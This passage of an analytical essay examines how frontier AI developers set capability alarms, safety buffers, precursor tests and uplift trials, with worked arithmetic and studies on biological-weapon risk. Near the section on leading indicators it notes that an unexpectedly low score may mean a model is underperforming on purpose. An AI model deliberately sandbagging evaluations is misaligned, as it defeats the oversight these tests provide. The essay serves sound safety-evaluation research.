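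Anthropic had already warned that measuring effective compute was an open research question and that the company might replace the concept. It measured gains from elicitation in calendar time because it had no better metric. These difficulties probably help explain why companies moved away from numerical schedules, but Anthropic gave a broader reason when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and it could not say definitively whether some models had passed them. The July 2026 version relies on developers to make a strong case for safety instead of relying on fixed safety levels. In that version, Anthropic says about automated research only that adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, "may be sensible".

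Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They also warn that when companies revise their frameworks without logging and explaining the changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment. The loss of the numbers could be either. The numbers were multiples of a quantity that nobody can measure well, so they were never a very firm promise, but they gave outsiders something to ask about.

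### When the tests cannot rule the danger out

Anthropic also used an alarm with no numerical cutoff. Under the May 2025 policy, it would treat a model as having crossed a threshold if its staff could not show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic expected that there might be a long period in which models were "not demonstrably close" to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk. This alarm should go off before a model becomes dangerous if the tests are easier than the dangerous tasks themselves.

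The main case was biological weapons, where Anthropic reported by February 2026 that its models succeeded at most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the same tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity", and in such cases it put the stronger safeguards in place as a precaution. OpenAI also responded to its model Astra before it had settled whether the model was at the Critical level.

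Better evidence could come from an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task when randomly assigned to work with or without the model. Such trials rarely settle a close case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sets its alarm at an uplift of 2, meaning that people with the model succeed twice as often. If 10 of 40 people succeed without the model and 19 of 40 succeed with it, the uplift is 1.9, which does not trigger the alarm. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 3.6, so the model might barely help or might more than triple the success rate. The developer would need more than 1,700 people in each group to bring the upper end of the interval within 10% of the estimate.

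Suppose the developer adds a guard band and clears a model only if the whole interval lies below 2. A model that gave no help, with 10 successes in each group, would not clear because its interval would reach 2.1. Chance differences between the groups would let some unhelpful models clear. But with 40 people in each group, a quarter of whom would succeed unaided, about six trials in ten would fail to clear a model that gives no help, and the developer would take precautions it didn't need.

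The buffer also has to cover the time a trial takes. If results arrive $T$ months after a test begins, the buffer becomes $(I + T + R)/D$. In 2025, Anthropic aimed to finish its testing and reach a decision within about a month, which in the example gives 2.5 doublings and an alarm at 7.1 hours. A six-month trial gives 3.75 doublings and an alarm at 3 hours. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get stronger evidence on biological risk but found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

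The experience supports the idea of an early alarm in one respect. Anthropic activated the stronger safeguards in May 2025 without having to wait for proof that a model was dangerous, and it reports that they came at reasonable cost. The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the case. A developer protecting the public can put what the measurement guide calls a guard band below the limit. A government considering restrictions on a whole industry may want one above it, as the police do with speeding drivers. The same ambiguous evidence can therefore be enough for the developer to act on but fall well short of what the government needs.

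The other limit is that a company can only use safeguards that exist. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND describes the security needed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers as "currently not possible". If nobody knows how long a safeguard will take to build, the company can't put an upper limit on its response time, so no buffer is certain to be large enough.

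### Under-elicitation

The buffer formula assumes that testers see everything the model can do. If their prompting, tools or fine-tuning fall short, the model can pass the alarm level without setting off the alarm. If testers bring out only half of the true task length, an alarm set at 8.4 hours goes off when the true figure is 16.8 hours, which uses up one doubling of the buffer. The remaining 1.25 doublings last 5 months, and up to 3 of those can pass before the next test, leaving the developer as little as 2 months for a six-month job. If testers bring out only a quarter, the alarm can come two months after the model reaches the dangerous level. In both cases the test results look the same as they would if the buffer were intact.

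Gaps of this size occur. Meta had run a set of security tests without any special elicitation, and Google's Project Naptime then used basic techniques to raise a model's score on one class of them from 5% to 100%. On the curve in the running example, even a rise from 5% to 50% corresponds to about three doublings, more than the whole buffer. The tests are unrelated to the curve, so this comparison shows only roughly how large the error could be. The gap should be smaller for testers who have already used fine-tuning and good tools.

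Methods for drawing out a model's abilities also keep improving after the test. Anthropic left a safety margin in its 2025 assessments in case somebody modified a model through its fine-tuning service, or stole it, and brought it over a threshold in the following months. It said these effects were very difficult to estimate given the state of research. Google DeepMind says tests for misuse need to be conservative because attackers may work much harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous skill. For automated AI research, it expects nobody to try significantly harder than it does, and it can also look at how much its own research has sped up.

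An older version of Anthropic's policy shows how a developer can count the same safety buffer twice. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage about deployed models found to be under-elicited, meaning that testing had missed some of their abilities. Anthropic would stop offering such a model to new customers and check existing uses for emergencies, but "given the safety buffer" it expected it would rarely need to withdraw the model. This works if the missed ability is smaller than the buffer. But the buffer also has to cover progress between tests and the time needed to build safeguards, and any part of it used up by poor prompting is no longer available for either. A safer rule would add a separate margin for missed abilities.

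### Whether a buffer needs a scale

The arithmetic above suggests that lowering the criterion gives advance warning only if we accept a disputable theory of what the tests measure. The guide to guard bands covers items distinguished by a single quantity, because the width of the band is the difference between two values of that quantity. The buffer formula likewise needs a scale on which equal steps take roughly equal time.

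Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it solves 20 of 40 equally hard hacking challenges, and the developer sets its alarm at half that number, 10. On the curve in the running example, where the log-odds of success fall by 1 with each doubling of task length, this gives a buffer of 1.1 doublings, or 4.4 months. On the flatter curve that METR's results imply, it gives 1.8 doublings, or 7.3 months. The developer needs 9 months, so it would have to set the alarm at 4 challenges on the first curve and 8 on the second. It can't choose between them without knowing how scores on the challenges relate to a scale of difficulty.

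Defenders of pass-fail tests can answer that expert judgement is enough. Without placing a model on a scale, an expert can say that it is very unlikely to be dangerous within nine months if it can't yet do a certain task. People make sensible allowances of this kind without a theory, and a generous margin tolerates a lot of imprecision. Google DeepMind explicitly lets expert assessments inform its alert thresholds. For some dangers there may be no alternative, because a margin of 2.25 doublings can only be subtracted from a threshold that has a position on a scale. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common threshold for biological risk from estimates of expected harm, but found the evidence too thin to support a number.

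A developer can have a useful buffer without a scale, as Anthropic's precautionary safeguards show. But an expert who says "not within nine months" is forecasting the pace of progress, and such forecasts can be wrong. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cyber range, but two did. If the pace doubles, a developer with a scale can see this from successive results and work out how far to lower the alarm, while one relying on judgement alone has to notice the change informally and guess the correction.

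A developer can set an alarm somewhere below the dangerous level without a latent scale, but needs one to match the buffer to a particular response time and keep it matched. Without a scale, a sensible developer would make the buffer much larger than seems necessary. That is easy when safeguards are cheap and ready, but hard when they are expensive or when an alarm means a halt.

### What early alarms cost

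If the alarm is set lower, more models that are not dangerous will set it off. With a buffer of 2.25 doublings and a correct doubling time, the safeguards are ready up to three months before a model crosses the threshold. With a buffer of 4 doublings, which also allows for measurement error, they are ready seven to ten months before. During that time the safeguards get in the way of legitimate work, and if progress stalls before the threshold, the danger never arrives. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers, which suggests that the classifiers block things those users have good reason to ask. Repeated early alarms may also teach staff to ignore them.

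A developer can weigh these costs against the harm of being late. Suppose each month of unnecessary safeguards costs $c$ and each month without necessary ones costs $h$. Let $q$ be the chance that the safeguards will be late. Moving the start of the work one month earlier saves $h$ if they would have been late and wastes $c$ if they would not. The two balance when $qh = (1 - q)c$, so the developer should accept a chance of lateness of

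$$q = \frac{c}{c + h}.$$

If a month of exposure is 19 times as bad as a month of unneeded safeguards, the developer should accept a 5% chance of being late. It should then size the buffer using a doubling time that the true one has only a 5% chance of falling below, rather than its best estimate. If the best estimate is 4 months but there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 2 months, the alarm should be set at 1.8 hours instead of 8.4.

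For a catastrophe, $h$ could be thousands of times larger than $c$, and almost every model would need safeguards under the formula. The result depends heavily on estimates nobody can make with confidence, and harm on this scale doesn't build up steadily month by month. Still, a developer that picks any buffer implicitly picks a value of $q$, and companies have said little about the values they use. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

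The drawbacks of an early alarm also depend on what it triggers. Building safeguards takes money and staff time, but only switching them on inconveniences users. A developer can therefore use two alarms. In the running example, with the six-month response time, a trip at 8.4 hours would start work on the safeguards. A trip at 23.8 hours, the level that allows only for the gap between quarterly tests, would switch on the finished safeguards. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds would work well as the second alarm if something else had already started the work.

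## Testing for skills that should come first

Without a reliable scale, a developer can't match its buffer to the time it needs. Testing for a precursor skill seems to avoid this problem because the developer doesn't have to measure how far the model is from the dangerous capability. For example, if an attacker must get into a network before taking it over, a model that can't get into networks can't take one over either.

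### What a missing skill shows

If a dangerous capability requires some skill and a model lacks that skill, then the model lacks the dangerous capability. A pass-fail test for the skill is enough here, because the argument doesn't require measuring how far the model is from the dangerous capability. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls such tests bottleneck assessments. For example, if experts believe that novices can't make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, testers check whether the model can get novices through laboratory work.

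A model that lacks the prerequisite skill P should also lack the dangerous capability, but a model that passes the test for P may still be far from that capability because it may lack something else the capability requires.

A skill is necessary only if there is no way around it. Anterola and colleagues distinguish attacks in which every step must succeed from stages where any of several routes will do. For example, an attacker can get into a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a flaw in the software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first route works 30% of the time and the second 20%, independently. At least one works 44% of the time ($1 - 0.7 \times 0.8$). A model that can't exploit flaws would still get in 30% of the time, so showing that it lacks that skill rules out very little. A test of whether a model can get in has to cover every route, including any that the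 testers haven't thought of.

For a bottleneck test to be reassuring, everyone involved, and any other model they use, must also lack the skill. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an attacker could combine a model that is good at ideas with another that is good at implementation. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from a Washington think tank, describes each attacker as starting with part of a ladder already built. A state laboratory has people, money and equipment, and needs a model to supply only the few rungs it lacks. A bottleneck test therefore applies to a particular kind of attacker, and a result that is reassuring about novices may not apply to experts.

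As for the second premise, a clear result may only mean that the testers failed to bring the skill out. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart add in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model that narrowly fails at a component skill might pick it up during the task itself, from material in its prompt. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) replies to this sort of criticism that evaluators can treat results as lower bounds and keep conservative safety margins. For a precursor test, that means testing an easier version of P. This is sensible, but to set the right margin, evaluators must estimate how quickly models get from the easier version to the full skill. Precursor testing was supposed to make that kind of estimate unnecessary.

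### When a precursor gives notice

Even if P is truly necessary, that guarantees only that it arrives no later than the danger. They could arrive on the same day. Let $T_P$ be the date when a model first has the precursor and $T_D$ the date when a model first has the dangerous capability. As with a buffer, a developer that tests every $I$ months and needs $R$ months to respond is sure to be ready only if

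$$T_D - T_P \ge I + R.$$

With quarterly tests and a six-month response, the precursor has to arrive at least nine months ahead:

| Gap between precursor and danger (months) | Notice (months) | When the safeguards are ready |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 to 12 | 3 to 6 months early |
| 5 | 2 to 5 | 1 to 4 months late |
| 2 | −1 to 2 | 4 to 7 months late |
| 0 | −3 to 0 | 6 to 9 months late |

Barnett and Thiergart describe three scenarios. In the one companies hope for, testers find the precursor early enough to put safeguards in place, as in the first row. In the next, the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability is shorter than the interval between tests, so the capability can appear before the next test, as in the third row. In the last, there is no warning period. They leave out the case in the second row, where the tests work as intended but the developer still runs out of time.

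Their no-warning scenario covers two failures. In the text, a precursor P and the dangerous capability appear together because some third factor, such as a better elicitation method, produces both. P may still be necessary in that case, and not finding it was still good evidence that the model tested wasn't yet dangerous. In the diagram's caption, the dangerous capability appears without P. P was then never necessary, and not finding it gave no reassurance either. This failure is worse, because a developer that trusts the precursor test may not test for the dangerous capability itself.

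They consider the approach unjustifiable because it assumes that measurable precursors exist and that evaluators will detect them in time. Their argument shows that a usable gap between the precursors and the dangerous capability isn't guaranteed, but how often the gap is missing is an empirical question.

### Whether components come first

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, using small language models whose developers had published copies saved during training. They wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires forming the "-ing" word and putting it in capitals. They checked about 20 saved copies of each model to see when it first did each task reliably.

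In 54 of the 76 cases counted, the composite task emerged no earlier than its components. It emerged before one of them in 19 cases and before both in 3. The expected order therefore failed 29% of the time, even though the designers had built the dependency into the tasks. The 54 cases also include any ties, in which a component would have given no advance warning.

A model can pass a test of a composite skill before it passes tests of the component skills, because a component test measures the skill in isolation. All three cases in which the composite came before both components involved giving a word's first letter. A model might do this correctly within a longer task but get it wrong when asked for the letter alone. The same could happen with tests for dangerous capabilities. Taking over a network requires getting into it, but a model could fail a particular break-in test and still get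 into a real network.

Other results are more favourable. Models trained on different data learned tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. A developer could therefore learn the order from one model and expect roughly the same in the next. The orders were this similar only when Liu and colleagues used a fixed accuracy threshold, such as 80%. Agreement fell substantially when they set the threshold as a share of each model's own best score, so a developer should define its precursors by an absolute level of performance.

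Knowing the component skills helped less in predicting when a model would learn a composite task. Liu and colleagues predicted each composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks that the model represented similarly internally. When they used only simple tasks, the average error in predicted accuracy rose by 13.5 percentage points. In one model with 7 billion parameters, it rose from about 7 points to 21.

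Experts' predictions of the order can be less accurate than this when nobody has built in dependencies between the skills. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) registered in advance the order in which three behavioural traits would appear as models became more capable. One trait, careful handling of safety, did not emerge with increasing capability in any of four families of commercial models, probably because training had already maximised it in the smallest ones. The other two appeared in the reverse of the predicted order in Google's Gemini 2.5. These traits are not dangerous skills, but the result is a reason not to assume that skills appear in the same order in every developer's models.

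The most optimistic evidence comes from signals within a single training run. According to *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), the appearance of a precursor circuit (a part of the network that a later ability builds on) and a graded behavioural score each give false alarms in some conditions, but together they forecast when the ability would emerge. The ability emerged at 1.11 to 1.36 times the point in training at which the joint signal appeared. For example, if the signal appeared on day 80 of a steady run, the ability would emerge between day 89 and day 109.

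That would be enough time to pause the run or restrict access to the model, but not to build safeguards that take months. The researchers measured the interval in their own training runs, and they advise other laboratories to measure theirs and to recheck it after any change to the training recipe that could alter the timing. A developer could do that for a harmless ability, but to calibrate the warning for a dangerous ability, it would first have to produce that ability repeatedly.

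### Knowledge tests in biology

The best evidence on precursors of a real danger comes from biology. Knowledge is an obvious candidate for a precursor, because a novice who wants to make a weapon has to find out how. It is also easy to test with written questions. Shah and colleagues note that such a test assumes the dangerous capability is highly correlated with the knowledge a model can convey.

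Models were soon scoring highly on these tests. According to CSIS, AISI found in 2025 that leading models had surpassed expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests. Evaluators could then no longer rule out a dangerous capability because a model lacked a prerequisite skill. Once scores neared the maximum, the tests couldn't measure how much closer each new model came to the dangerous capability, a limitation of benchmarks that the Frontier Model Forum also lists. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations of AI research have also saturated and no longer register gains.

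Testers can move on to a precursor skill closer to the dangerous capability, such as writing a workable plan. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure, compared with people using only the internet. But writing a plan is still a long way from completing the laboratory work.

### A trial with 153 novices

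Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested laboratory work directly. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together model a virology workflow. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI models, but no scientific guidance. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

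The main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group did, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference could easily be due to chance. With so few completions, the AI group's true rate could have been anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's to more than two and a half times as high.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI models raised the success rate 1.4-fold for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but the interval includes no benefit. The central estimate would not have triggered an alarm set at a twofold uplift, though the data don't rule out a true figure above two.

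The researchers also measured partial progress by splitting four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who got that far was higher in the AI group. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI models helped people progress further. So the pass-fail measure detected no effect in a trial where the graded measure showed a probable one. The graded result doesn't establish that more people would eventually have finished the tasks.

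The trial had less statistical power than planned. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At the completion rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a null result was likely even if the models helped considerably.

It's also hard to say whether the trial overstates or understates the danger. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to get materials or set up, which would stop many real attackers. But real attackers might have more than eight weeks, more skill at getting answers out of a model, and newer models. Developers have released several generations since that summer. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

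Models had reached expert level on knowledge tests without making novices much more likely to complete the laboratory work in the trial, so knowledge seemed to come before the dangerous capability, as a precursor should. But the trial doesn't show how long before. The gap may be years, or it may already have closed with models that nobody has tested in this way.

The trial also showed that researchers had misjudged which steps would be hard. They expected growing cells in culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or an AI model. Other steps were considerably harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested. A developer that had chosen cell culture as its precursor skill would have been testing whether a model helps with something many novices can do without one.

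### An early indicator for new weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and the lower one can serve as a precursor to the higher one. The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, a model must be able to find and combine published knowledge before it can go beyond it. CB-1 is therefore necessary for CB-2 but not sufficient.

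This is a plausible use of necessary-condition reasoning. While models were below CB-1, Anthropic could rule out CB-2 without testing for it. It can no longer do this, because it treats even Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. Every stronger model will presumably reach CB-1 too, so a CB-1 test can't distinguish a model that is just past CB-1 from one that is about to reach CB-2.

The remaining option is to test for CB-2 more directly, which is slow. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined Anthropic's conclusion that this model could not replace the very specialised expertise needed for a novel weapon. The reviewers criticised the assessment for relying on labour-intensive evaluations. As far as they knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026.

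Anthropic has also changed the higher threshold. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people develop novel weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The new wording seems to describe a more capable model. If so, the new definition widens the gap between CB-1 and CB-2 without any change in the models or the danger.

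### A ladder of precursors

When a model already has a precursor skill, one response is to test for a series of increasingly advanced precursors. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose breaking each high-impact capability into precursors that lie on a gradient towards a "red line", the level at which the risk is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about each precursor as soon as they found it, and the institutes would protect the information more strictly as models got closer to the red line. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) goes further and suggests that companies should replace their differing capability thresholds with a standard set of precursors. It describes precursors as causally connected, since a model needs the smaller components to gain the more advanced capability.

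Social scientists model such a ladder with the Guttman scale. *MOOCs Meet Measurement Theory* (2015), a paper on measuring students' skills in online courses, illustrates it with arithmetic skills that run from counting to division. Anyone who has mastered division should have mastered all the easier skills. Five skills allow 32 possible combinations of mastered skills, but a perfect Guttman scale permits only six: none, the first, the first two, and so on up to all five. The number of skills a person has mastered therefore shows exactly which ones they are.

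A proposed ladder of precursor skills can be tested by checking whether models trip its rungs in order. Suppose 12 models each take five precursor tests, giving 60 verdicts. If 6 verdicts are out of place, for example because a model trips the fourth test but not the second, the ladder reproduces 90% of the results. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) offers a related score for how consistently a model that solves a hard problem also solves an easier version of it.

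Test results can confirm the order of the rungs only on the part of the ladder that models have already climbed, but the warning has to come from the part they haven't. Suppose models have tripped the first three rungs and none has tripped the fourth rung or the dangerous capability at the top. Every verdict on the top two rungs is then a clear, and the results would be the same if the order of those two were reversed. The developer therefore depends on a causal argument that the fourth skill is necessary for the dangerous capability, or on the hope that dangerous skills emerge in as stable an order as Liu and colleagues found for simple ones.

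### Whether the ladder is a scale under another name

If models fit a Guttman pattern, the ladder implies a hidden quantity, even though some people may like it because each rung is a separate test with a clear criterion and seems to need none. The highest rung a model trips then summarises all its test results. Models and tests lie on a single line, with each model above the tests it trips and below the tests it clears. This line is an ordinal latent scale, meaning that it has an order but no distances.

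In the Rasch formula with a slope $a$, which Epoch uses, a model whose ability is half a unit above a test's difficulty trips the test 62% of the time when $a = 1$ and 99.3% of the time when $a = 10$. As $a$ grows without limit, the results approach a perfect Guttman scale, in which every model trips all the tests below its level and none above it. *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* (2019) shows that the Guttman structure also appears in all three classical families of statistical models for ordered categories.

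Defenders of the ladder can reasonably reply that they justify each rung separately, by arguing that a model can't do one task without being able to do another. They don't have to claim that a quantity such as "weapons ability" exists. This causal argument is an advantage over a difficulty score that researchers infer only from which models fail. Some dependencies also branch. An attack might require both long-range planning and skill at finding flaws, with neither coming before the other, and then the models can't all be placed on a single line.

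The reply shows that a set of prerequisites need not be a scale. But anyone who arranges the prerequisites in one order and treats a model's position as closeness to danger, as the proposals for a gradient do, is using an ordinal latent scale. This assumes a theory about the order of the prerequisites but not about the distances between them, which they would need to predict when a model will reach the dangerous level.

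A ladder shows a developer which skill to look for next, and if the order holds, a clear on the next rung rules out everything above it. It doesn't show when the model will reach that rung. In the running example, if the last rung before the danger requires 8.4-hour tasks, the model reaches it nine months before the danger. If that rung requires 30-hour tasks, the model reaches it less than two months before, even though the rungs are in the same order.

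The dates when past models passed each test don't reliably predict when a model will pass the next one. If models first passed three successive tests four months apart, a model may pass the fourth after another four months, but only if the designers happened to space the tests evenly in difficulty. Adding a test midway between two others would halve the time between passes, even though models would be improving at the same rate.

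The missing dates matter less if the developer attaches part of the response to each rung, as Pistillo and Stix do with information sharing. If each rung triggers the work that the next one requires, the developer doesn't have to know when the danger will come. It still has to finish that work before a model reaches the next rung, but the work for one rung takes less time than the whole response.

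### How developers choose leading indicators

Developers also watch for signals that usually rise along with dangerous capabilities, whether or not those capabilities depend on them. The Frontier Model Forum calls these leading indicators. They are quick comparisons between a new model and earlier ones, using benchmark scores or perplexity on scientific and technical text. Some developers monitor them throughout training, and a few have built dashboards that show them in real time.

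The Forum says developers should compare models on benchmarks whose scores correlate strongly with broader capabilities, are not already close to the maximum, and do not change much when testers reword a question. It recommends no fixed list, because the best indicators can differ between training runs. It advises developers to look for large departures from the pattern of earlier generations. It also says that an unexpectedly low score may deserve investigation, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

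A low score on a leading indicator doesn't rule out a dangerous capability the way a missing prerequisite skill would, because a model with modest general scores may still be dangerous in one field. The Forum reports that some developers exempt models below a certain amount of training computation from thorough assessment, unless the models have specialised capabilities, as those trained mainly on biological sequences may. It also says that a new ability to help with laboratory work could justify thoroughly assessing even a model that scores below the frontier.

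These indicators are meant to show which models need closer testing. The comparisons take days, while a bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold can take up to a couple of weeks. The Forum cautions that no one can yet reliably predict how a gain on a particular benchmark will translate into real-world capability. Some developers have begun to explore tests that use tasks of graduated difficulty, measure component skills or give partial credit, which could show progress on a hard task before any model completes it.

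## Testing more often and holding a model back

If a developer's tests detect a dangerous capability level only once a model has reached it, testing more often lets the developer find out sooner. It still needs just as much time to prepare safeguards after the alarm, and the usual solution is to hold the model back during that time. The developer can argue that a late alarm does no harm as long as the model stays inside the company until the safeguards are ready.

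### What a shorter interval gains

In the running example, quarterly tests detected the crossing about a month late. With a test every $I$ months, the detection lag can be anything up to $I$ months and averages $I/2$, since the crossing is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests. The table adds this average lag to response times of eight months and one month.

| Time between tests | Longest lag (months) | Average lag (months) | Average gap, eight-month response | Average gap, one-month response |
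|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 3 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| One month | 1 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| One week | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 1.1 |

Switching from quarterly to monthly tests shortens the gap by about 10% if the response takes eight months and by 40% if it takes one. Frequent testing therefore helps developers most when they can already respond quickly. However, testing more often cannot make the lead time positive while the criterion stays at the dangerous level.

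The table assumes a test that never misses. If the test catches a dangerous model only half the time, the average lag triples, to 4.5 months with quarterly tests and 1.5 months with monthly ones. Frequent testing looks better in that case, but only if one miss doesn't make the next more likely. If the test missed because of weak elicitation, a tester who repeats the same poor prompts a month later will probably miss the capability again.

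### The P-F interval

Reliability-centred maintenance, a method that grew out of airline engineering, has a rule for when inspection is worth doing. The rule uses two points in the life of a part. Potential failure (P) is the earliest point at which an inspector can detect that the part is starting to fail. Functional failure (F) is the point at which the part stops doing its job. The time between them is the P-F interval.

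Suppose a worn pump bearing starts to vibrate measurably nine weeks before it seizes. If an inspector visits every twelve weeks, the bearing can start to vibrate and seize between visits. If the inspector visits every four weeks, the owner gets at least five weeks' notice, which is enough if a new bearing arrives within five weeks. So inspection helps only if there is a detectable warning stage, and the time between visits has to be short enough that the owner can still make the repair before that stage ends.

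If a part gives no detectable sign that it is about to fail, engineers replace it on a schedule, redesign the machine or accept the failure, rather than inspect it more often. For equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as a smoke alarm, they check whether it has already failed. Pressing the alarm's button shows whether it works now, but not whether it will work next week. People accept this because a broken smoke alarm hurts nobody until there is a fire.

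A pass-fail test at the dangerous level, like a smoke-alarm check, gives no advance warning however often the developer runs it, because P and F coincide and the interval between them is zero. Setting the alarm at a task length of 8.4 hours, the level from the buffer calculation, creates an interval of nine months if task length doubles every four months. Testing monthly instead of quarterly would let the developer raise the alarm to about 11.9 hours and still be sure of six months' notice. But if task length doubled every two months, the interval from 8.4 hours would shrink to 4.5 months, and even daily tests couldn't give six months' notice.

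Developers also can't learn the length of the interval from past failures the way engineers do, and each new generation of models may go through the warning stage faster than the last.

### How often developers test

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations as a common element of companies' policies, and gives the examples of testing before deployment, during training and after deployment. Google DeepMind and Anthropic used to specify numerical intervals between evaluations but no longer do.

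OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company commits to reassess at least every six months whether its safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities. Six months is 1.5 doublings in the running example, so the best model would go from 40-hour to 113-hour tasks in that time. But the commitment concerns reports, and OpenAI may test its models much more often.

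A fixed schedule is also a poor guide to when a model needs testing. OpenAI writes in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. To keep up, it has built a growing set of automated tests, which it uses alongside slower examinations by experts.

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and published the results, then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). The newer checkpoint did better on both cyber ranges, and AISI concluded that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases".

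A developer that tests once per named model can therefore have an out-of-date result within weeks. Ideally it would test again whenever the model changes enough to matter, but judging that requires some measure of capability. Effective compute was meant to be such a measure, but companies found it hard to apply.

### Trials that are too slow to repeat

Automated tests can run every week, but the most direct evidence on weapons comes from trials that measure how much a model helps people, which can't run that often. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that large trials can take months to plan, run and analyse, while models advance from week to week.

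Suppose a trial takes six months and tests the best model available when it begins. If the developer runs trials back to back, the trials will detect that a model has crossed the threshold six to twelve months after it happens. The lag is longest when the model crosses just after a trial starts, because the next trial begins six months later. Starting a new trial every month would cut the lag to between six and seven months, but six trials would then be running at any one time. If each were as large as the laboratory trial with 153 novices, they would need 918 participants at once.

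Most existing trials are much smaller. Of nine comparisons that Vaccaro and colleagues list, four had no reported sample size and two had ten or fewer people in each group. Vaccaro and colleagues want larger trials because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm.

One proposal is to use past human trials to fit a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, so that the trials don't have to be repeated constantly. A developer could then estimate a new minor version's uplift within days. It would run another human trial only as a spot check, or when the estimate passed a set level.

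This would make frequent checks practical, but there is little data to fit the formula to. On one task, reconstructing a virus, Anthropic measured uplifts of 1.32, 1.82 and 1.97 for three successive models, and a formula that uses several benchmarks can fit three points perfectly without predicting anything. The formula also needs benchmarks that can still distinguish strong models from stronger ones, and many biology tests no longer can. Finally, the formula is a graded measure, so a developer that chose pass-fail trials to avoid relying on a scale would still rely on one between trials.

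### If harm needs release

Many of the harms that worry governments happen only if outsiders can use the model. An outsider can't get help with a weapon from a model that only the developer's staff can reach. On this view the important moment is the release, which the developer controls. The developer tests the finished model and, if it trips the test, holds it back until the safeguards are ready. The alarm could then come months after the crossing and still be soon enough. In that case, $R - L$ measures how many months the developer has to wait before selling the model, rather than how long the public is in danger.

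Holding a model back requires no forecast, latent scale or precursor skill, and it works even if the capability appears in a single leap, in which case a buffer or a trend line would fail. The test result applies to the model that the developer wants to release, so nobody has to extrapolate from a weaker one. The developer also has a good reason to start work on safeguards before the test detects the capability, since it loses sales every month that the model is held back without them. Holding back therefore weakens premise 4 of the argument as well as contradicting premise 5.

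Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this for misuse, if evaluators are better than attackers at finding a model's dangerous abilities. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they say evaluations can indicate the latest point at which somebody must act.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, holding a model back is enough at the High level but not at Critical. The company does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also have safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

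### GPT-6 Astra from July to November 2026

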